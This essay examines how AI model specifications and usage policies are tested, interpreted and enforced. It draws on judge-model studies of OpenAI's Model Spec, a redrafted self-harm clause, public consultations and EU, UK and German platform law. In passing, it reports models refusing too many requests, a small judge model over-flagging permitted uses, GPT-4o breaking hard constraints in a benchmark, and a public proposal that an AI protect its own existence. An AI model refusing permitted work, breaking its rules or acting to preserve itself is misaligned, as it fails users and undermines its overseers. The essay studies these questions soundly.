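The largest test so far examined OpenAI's Model Spec. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They had three models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers then added versions in which the user leaned towards one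 value. This brought the total to more than 410,000 requests, and they worked mainly with 300,000 that were reasonably distinct.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

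Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things. The five OpenAI models in the test were all supposed to follow the same Spec, so disagreement among them is more revealing. Three judge models voted on whether each answer complied. Where the five models answered most alike, all five failed 0.7 percent of the time, and where they differed most, all five failed 9.7 percent of the time. Five different answers give five chances to satisfy the Spec, so when they all fail, the Spec itself may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions in it. For example, OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions but also to avoid giving out risky information, and these two rules conflict when a request could come from either a researcher or a dangerous person.

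The judges often disagreed as well. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged a problem in 48.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 percent and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5 percent. Pairs of judges agreed 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the time, with an average of 72.3 percent. Judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (72.3 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a user asked how a bank's algorithm assesses loans and received a simplified example. Claude accepted the example as teaching material, but o3 flagged it as unlicensed financial advice without a disclaimer.

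The researchers designed the requests to be hard, so ordinary conversations would probably produce less disagreement. Three of the five authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme and were testing a competitor's document, though they chose it because it was the only detailed specification public at the time.

A Princeton group still found wide disagreement when it used real conversations (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*). The group turned the principles in Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 56 rules and had five open models judge whether chatbots' answers complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models split in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they split in more than 85 percent. Unanimity among five models is a demanding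 standard, but a rule that fails it that often gives little guidance.

The group then tried two remedies that lawyers use for vague statutes. One was to tell the judges how to read a rule, for instance narrowly or according to its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, but the best method varied by rule.

The other remedy was to reword the rules. The researchers had one model apply each rule under 12 methods of interpretation and measured how much its verdicts varied, using entropy, which is zero when all the verdicts agree. Changing a duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity" into a duty to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. The new version is hardly more precise to a human reader, so the method may partly be finding phrases that one model happens to read consistently. Another revision replaced a duty to "discourage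 and oppose" torture with a duty not to promote or condone it. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, but the revision made the rule easier to apply by requiring less, since an answer that avoids the subject now complies.

In November 2026 the same laboratory reported that models also read a rule differently when they see it alongside other rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) simplified OpenAI's Spec to 57 rules and asked six models to judge 500 conversations, first one rule at a time and then with all the rules together. Depending on the model, verdicts on 65 to 79 percent of the rules changed significantly when the model saw the whole set, nearly always becoming more lenient. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks.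 Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it read only the rule against regulated advice, but found no breach of any rule when it read all 57.

The two methods conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40 to 80 percent when there were 57. Some of that increase comes from asking more questions. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of good answers under each rule, and the errors are independent, 57 separate questions will produce at least one false alarm for 68 percent of good answers. But false alarms do not explain why judges become more lenient about a rule when they see it alongside others. Explicitly ranking the rules and training the judge each reduced the conflicts.

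Lawyers may face a similar problem. The Raines' lawyers rely on single clauses of the Model Spec, while OpenAI can answer from the whole document, and both sides could be reading it sincerely.

The choice of judge would also matter to a regulator that counted violations. *BMMS* (2026) tests models against their makers' own rules. In its tests, GPT-4o broke hard constraints in 9, 14 or 17 of 40 cases, depending on whether the judge came from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. If a regulator fined each violation, the total under the strictest judge would be almost double the total under the most lenient.

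Vague wording can let a rule cover situations its author did not foresee. He and colleagues accept this, but point out that courts and agencies exist to settle what a vague statute means, while AI training has no equivalent. People also defend vague wording as a way to get opponents to agree. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) looked for that effect in public consultations on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, and found that vaguer proposals did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. The evidence is tentative because the researchers measured vagueness with simulated readers, whose scores matched those of real people only moderately well in the one area the researchers checked.

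### One clause, rewritten

From January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy contained the rule "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others", followed by examples such as promoting suicide, using weapons and injuring people. The rule was in force when Adam Raine died and when OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar. OpenAI could have written it more like this invented version:

1. "Harmful use" means asking for help to plan, carry out, encourage or hide serious physical injury to anyone, including yourself. Talking about your feelings, asking for support, and writing fiction or research are not harmful use unless you ask for that kind of help.
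2. This rule binds the account holder and any business that offers our model to others. It does not bind their families or anyone else.
3. You must not engage in harmful use. If you are thinking about suicide, we encourage you to contact a crisis line or someone you trust, but you do not break this rule if you don't.
4. This is version 3, in force from 1 March 2025. Our archive has every earlier version, with the changes marked and our reasons for them.
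5. If you break this rule, we may warn you, limit your account or close it. We will tell you which messages led to our decision and whether an official asked us to act. You may appeal within 30 days to someone who took no part in the decision. We will inform the police if two trained reviewers find a credible risk that you will seriously injure another person, even if we do not know when or where.
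6. People outside this agreement may rely on our promise to report such risks. Nothing here reduces our own legal duties, and accepting it does not waive any legal right or privilege.

The definition would have narrowed OpenAI's defence in *Raine*. OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, and under the old wording it could point to almost anything he wrote about suicide. Under the new wording it would have to identify messages in which he asked for help harming himself, and his appeals for comfort would not count. The change could also help OpenAI, because a jury might take a breach of a specific rule more seriously.

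A drafter can test such a definition before publishing it by giving it to varied readers along with concrete cases, as Dong and colleagues recommend. In simplified form, the disagreement score for a case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of readers who think the text permits it. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when readers split evenly. If 27 of 30 readers think the clause permits a poem about despair, the score is 0.36. If they split 15 to 15 over a novelist who asks how a character could hide a knife, the score is 1, and the definition needs work. In their tests, asking a model how ambiguous a text seems was a poor substitute for this method.

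Whoever applies a long definition may also skip its exceptions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares models that label conversations using detailed definitions. In 93 percent of the cases where the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with the larger Opus 4.6, Nano flagged too much, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions after it. A company that uses a small model to screen accounts could therefore flag uses that its published rule allows.

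Point 2, naming whom the rule binds, would also have made it harder for OpenAI to hold its terms against Adam's parents in *Raine*, since they never accepted those terms. OpenAI could still argue that Adam himself was partly at fault.

Point 3 separates the prohibition from the advice. If OpenAI had put its ban on encouraging self-harm under a separate heading in the February 2025 Model Spec, the Raines' lawyers would have found it much harder to argue that the company had replaced a prohibition with advice.

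A dated archive would have shown when OpenAI relaxed its criteria for police referrals, and so how long the company had to reconsider Van Rootselaar's account before the attack. Researchers now have to do some of the record-keeping themselves. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of AI providers' terms, lists the date and link for each document because the wording can change.

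Companies also need archives to keep track of their own rules. In 2021 Facebook told the Oversight Board that it had mislaid an internal exception for three years after failing to carry it over to a new review system. The exception let users discuss the prison conditions of people on Facebook's list of dangerous individuals. While it was missing, Instagram removed a post about the solitary confinement of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan.

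Under point 5, OpenAI's staff could not have declined to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025 just because no attack seemed imminent. They might still have decided that the risk was not credible, so the rule would not have guaranteed a report. It would also have led to more mistaken reports about other users. The promise to disclose officials' requests would have helped the Instagram user in the London drill case, who never learned that the police were involved. A company would need to be able to delay that notice when giving it could endanger someone.

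The last point would have helped British Columbia, which may have to show that someone relied on OpenAI's practice of reporting threats, so OpenAI's lawyers would probably want to delete it. If the company instead wrote that outsiders may not rely on its reports, a court might give the disclaimer some weight, but the police would at least know not to count on OpenAI to report threats. The sentence about privilege is meant to help people like Bradley Heppner. It could not bind a judge, since courts decide what is privileged, but it would be harder to treat a user's acceptance of terms that included it as a sign that he did not care about confidentiality.

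### Asking the public

Some AI companies have asked the public for help with their model specifications, starting with Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project in 2023. About 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 principles for a chatbot and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic kept the principles with broad support across opinion groups, rewrote them in the form its training method required, and trained a small model on the result. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The new model showed less social bias than one trained on that constitution and did equally well at maths and language. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

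He and colleagues criticise the project from a lawyer's point of view. Some proposals contradicted each other, and one participant wanted the AI to protect its own existence at all costs. Anthropic filtered the proposals, but the public had no formal way to challenge what the company removed, and some of the remaining principles were still too vague to apply consistently. Voting on a short sentence also does not test how people would want a model to apply it.

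OpenAI instead started from its existing text, the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and it made changes where they did not. OpenAI chose which of the resulting proposals to adopt, defer or reject, but it released the data, so outsiders can check its summary.

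Outside comment does not guarantee a good rule. OpenAI based its February 2025 revision of the Model Spec partly on external feedback, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), but the Raines say this version made ChatGPT more dangerous.

Microsoft consulted the public earlier in the process, while the code of conduct for its own models was still a draft. It opened the consultation on 14 September with *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development from 2027. Comments can have more influence on a draft than on a rule the company has already trained into a model. It will be hard to tell whether they do unless Microsoft publishes them and explains which ones it rejected.

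### Outside adjudicators and courts

Helping to write a rule doesn't give people a remedy when the company misapplies it. Meta's Oversight Board can provide a remedy by ordering Meta to restore a post, as it did with the drill video.

The Board has also made Meta state its penalties more clearly. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely. The Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and it told the company to choose a proper penalty within six months. Facebook then set the suspension at two years and published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest.

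Meta's Oversight Board has limited reach. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions. Its policy recommendations don't bind Meta, which funds it through a trust. No leading AI developer appears to have set up an equivalent. Such a body could review account closures much as the Board reviews posts, but models refuse too many requests for it to hear every complaint about a refusal. It would do better to examine samples of refusals and recommend changes to the model's specification.

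German courts have gone further, using ordinary contract law. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for two users after Facebook deleted their posts about migrants as hate speech and restricted their accounts. The posts were not criminal. The court accepted that the users had agreed to Facebook's 2018 terms by clicking a button in a pop-up window, and that a private network may forbid more than the law does.

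Facebook lost because its terms did not commit it to a fair procedure for users. German law invalidates standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party, and the court weighed the users' freedom of expression against the company's freedom to run its business. It held that Facebook had to commit itself in its terms to telling users when it removed a post, giving reasons, letting them respond and then deciding again. Facebook could do this after removing a post, but it normally had to hear the user before suspending an account. Without that commitment, the relevant clauses were void, and Facebook had to restore the posts.

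This approach lets the company choose its rules but requires it to give users a hearing. A German whose chatbot account is closed could make a similar claim, but it might be weaker because the court was protecting people who wanted to speak to others on a large public network. Enforcing the ruling also depends on users being willing to sue, and both of these users had to go to the country's highest civil court.

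### Statutes on how companies apply their terms

The EU has since made similar duties law. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services to explain the restrictions in their terms in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". The explanation must cover the tools they use, including algorithms and human review, and how to complain. Services must also tell users about significant changes and apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights.

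Other articles of the Act require hosting services to give users reasons for a restriction, and require most platforms to offer an internal appeal and cooperate with independent dispute bodies. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that the social network X had breached the duty to give reasons by not properly explaining a restriction to Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher. X had made his account harder to find after he posted about a European proposal on child abuse material. Unlike the German users, Mekić did not have to persuade the court to find a duty to give reasons in the contract.

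If the drill case had arisen in the EU, Article 14 would have required Meta to describe more of its method for judging veiled threats. The user might still not have learned about the police. The Act requires companies to mention, where relevant, that a decision followed a formal notice of illegal content, but the London police had not alleged that the track was illegal. Users may therefore not learn that an official was involved if the official cited only the company's rules.

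Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 tries to hold the largest platforms to their own terms. They must have systems to ensure that they remove content or ban users only as their terms allow, apart from exceptions such as illegal content, and that they act when their terms say they will. The terms must be detailed enough for users to be reasonably certain when the company would be justified in acting. Platforms must also tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if their content is wrongly removed. California takes a similar approach to safety frameworks, but the British duties cover promises that concern users. These duties apply only to platforms on a register that the regulator, Ofcom, was due to publish in 2025 but postponed into 2026.

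Neither law fits chatbots well. The British duties protect content that users post for other users, so they would not cover an AI model's refusal to answer a question. Article 14 applies to "intermediary" services, which carry or store other people's information, whereas a chatbot's provider generates the answers itself. A shared chat link or a built-in search engine may bring parts of the service under the Act. Legislators who wanted the same protection for AI users would have to extend these duties to usage policies and account bans, and decide separately what explanation a company must give for a refusal trained into its model.

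### Free access to texts with legal force

These forms of review help little if people cannot read the rule. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). Two nonprofits had asked the European Commission for four technical standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused because it wanted to protect the commercial interests of the private standards bodies that had written the standards and sold copies.

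The court annulled the refusal. It reasoned that these standards were part of EU law, because the Commission had requested them and published references to them, and a manufacturer that followed them gained a legal presumption that its product was safe. People needed to see the standards to check whether a product met the law's requirements. The court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on the rule of law and the principle of openness. It did not decide whether copyright protected the standards. The year before, an American appeals court had held that a nonprofit could post standards incorporated into law without infringing copyright.

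The judgment should apply to the technical standards under the EU AI Act once the Commission publishes references to them, so a small firm that builds a recruitment tool could ask to read them for free. Its reasoning extends to any text that changes what the law requires of other people, though the judgment does not directly cover a company's usage policy, which no public body commissioned. Officials and courts also rely on text that is not public, such as the exact wording of OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, the redacted parts of safety frameworks and the full contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

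Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this material, such as details of how to defeat a safeguard. A workable rule would bar officials and courts from using a company's text against anyone who could not have read it at the time. The state could still enforce a confidential safety framework against the company that wrote it. Courts would also need the version in force on the relevant day, and users should keep the right to see that version after the company posts a new one.

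### The costs of better rules

Consultation and notice slow a company down. If users discover a new way to make sexual images of children, a ban should not have to wait 30 days. The company could issue an urgent rule immediately and let it expire after, say, 90 days unless the company publishes reasons for keeping it. This would not help with rules that a developer trains into a model, because changing the model may take months even if the text can be changed quickly. A published specification can therefore be newer or older than the version a model follows, and the company should state which models follow which version.

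Clear rules also help people who want to evade them. If OpenAI announced that it reports credible threats against other people, a user planning an attack might present the plan as a novel or switch to another chatbot. Secrecy is not a reliable defence, though, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account without knowing OpenAI's threshold. Companies can reduce the risk by publishing the standard and the appeal process while keeping their detection methods confidential. But confidential methods can hide serious errors. Meta's error in the drill case came partly from how it read slang, which a published rule on threats would not have revealed. A regulator or independent auditor should therefore be able to examine the confidential methods and samples of actual decisions.

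Public participation can also lend legitimacy to decisions that the company still controls. OpenAI can tell a court or a legislature that people around the world largely agree with its Model Spec, although it wrote the Spec, designed the survey and chose which objections to accept. The consultation may have improved the text, but it did not give the public the right to change it. Simulated consultation would make this problem of legitimacy worse. Dong and colleagues warn that replacing people with models could "lend a veneer of stakeholder consultation" to a process that involved no stakeholders.

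Outside review carries a similar risk. Meta can point to the Oversight Board as a check on its power while declining the Board's policy recommendations, and a developer could do the same with its own panel. A company that wants credit for sharing power should state, before a consultation or review begins, which results will bind it and who can enforce them. Any conditions for a binding result must also be achievable, unlike the turnout Facebook required for its users' vote.
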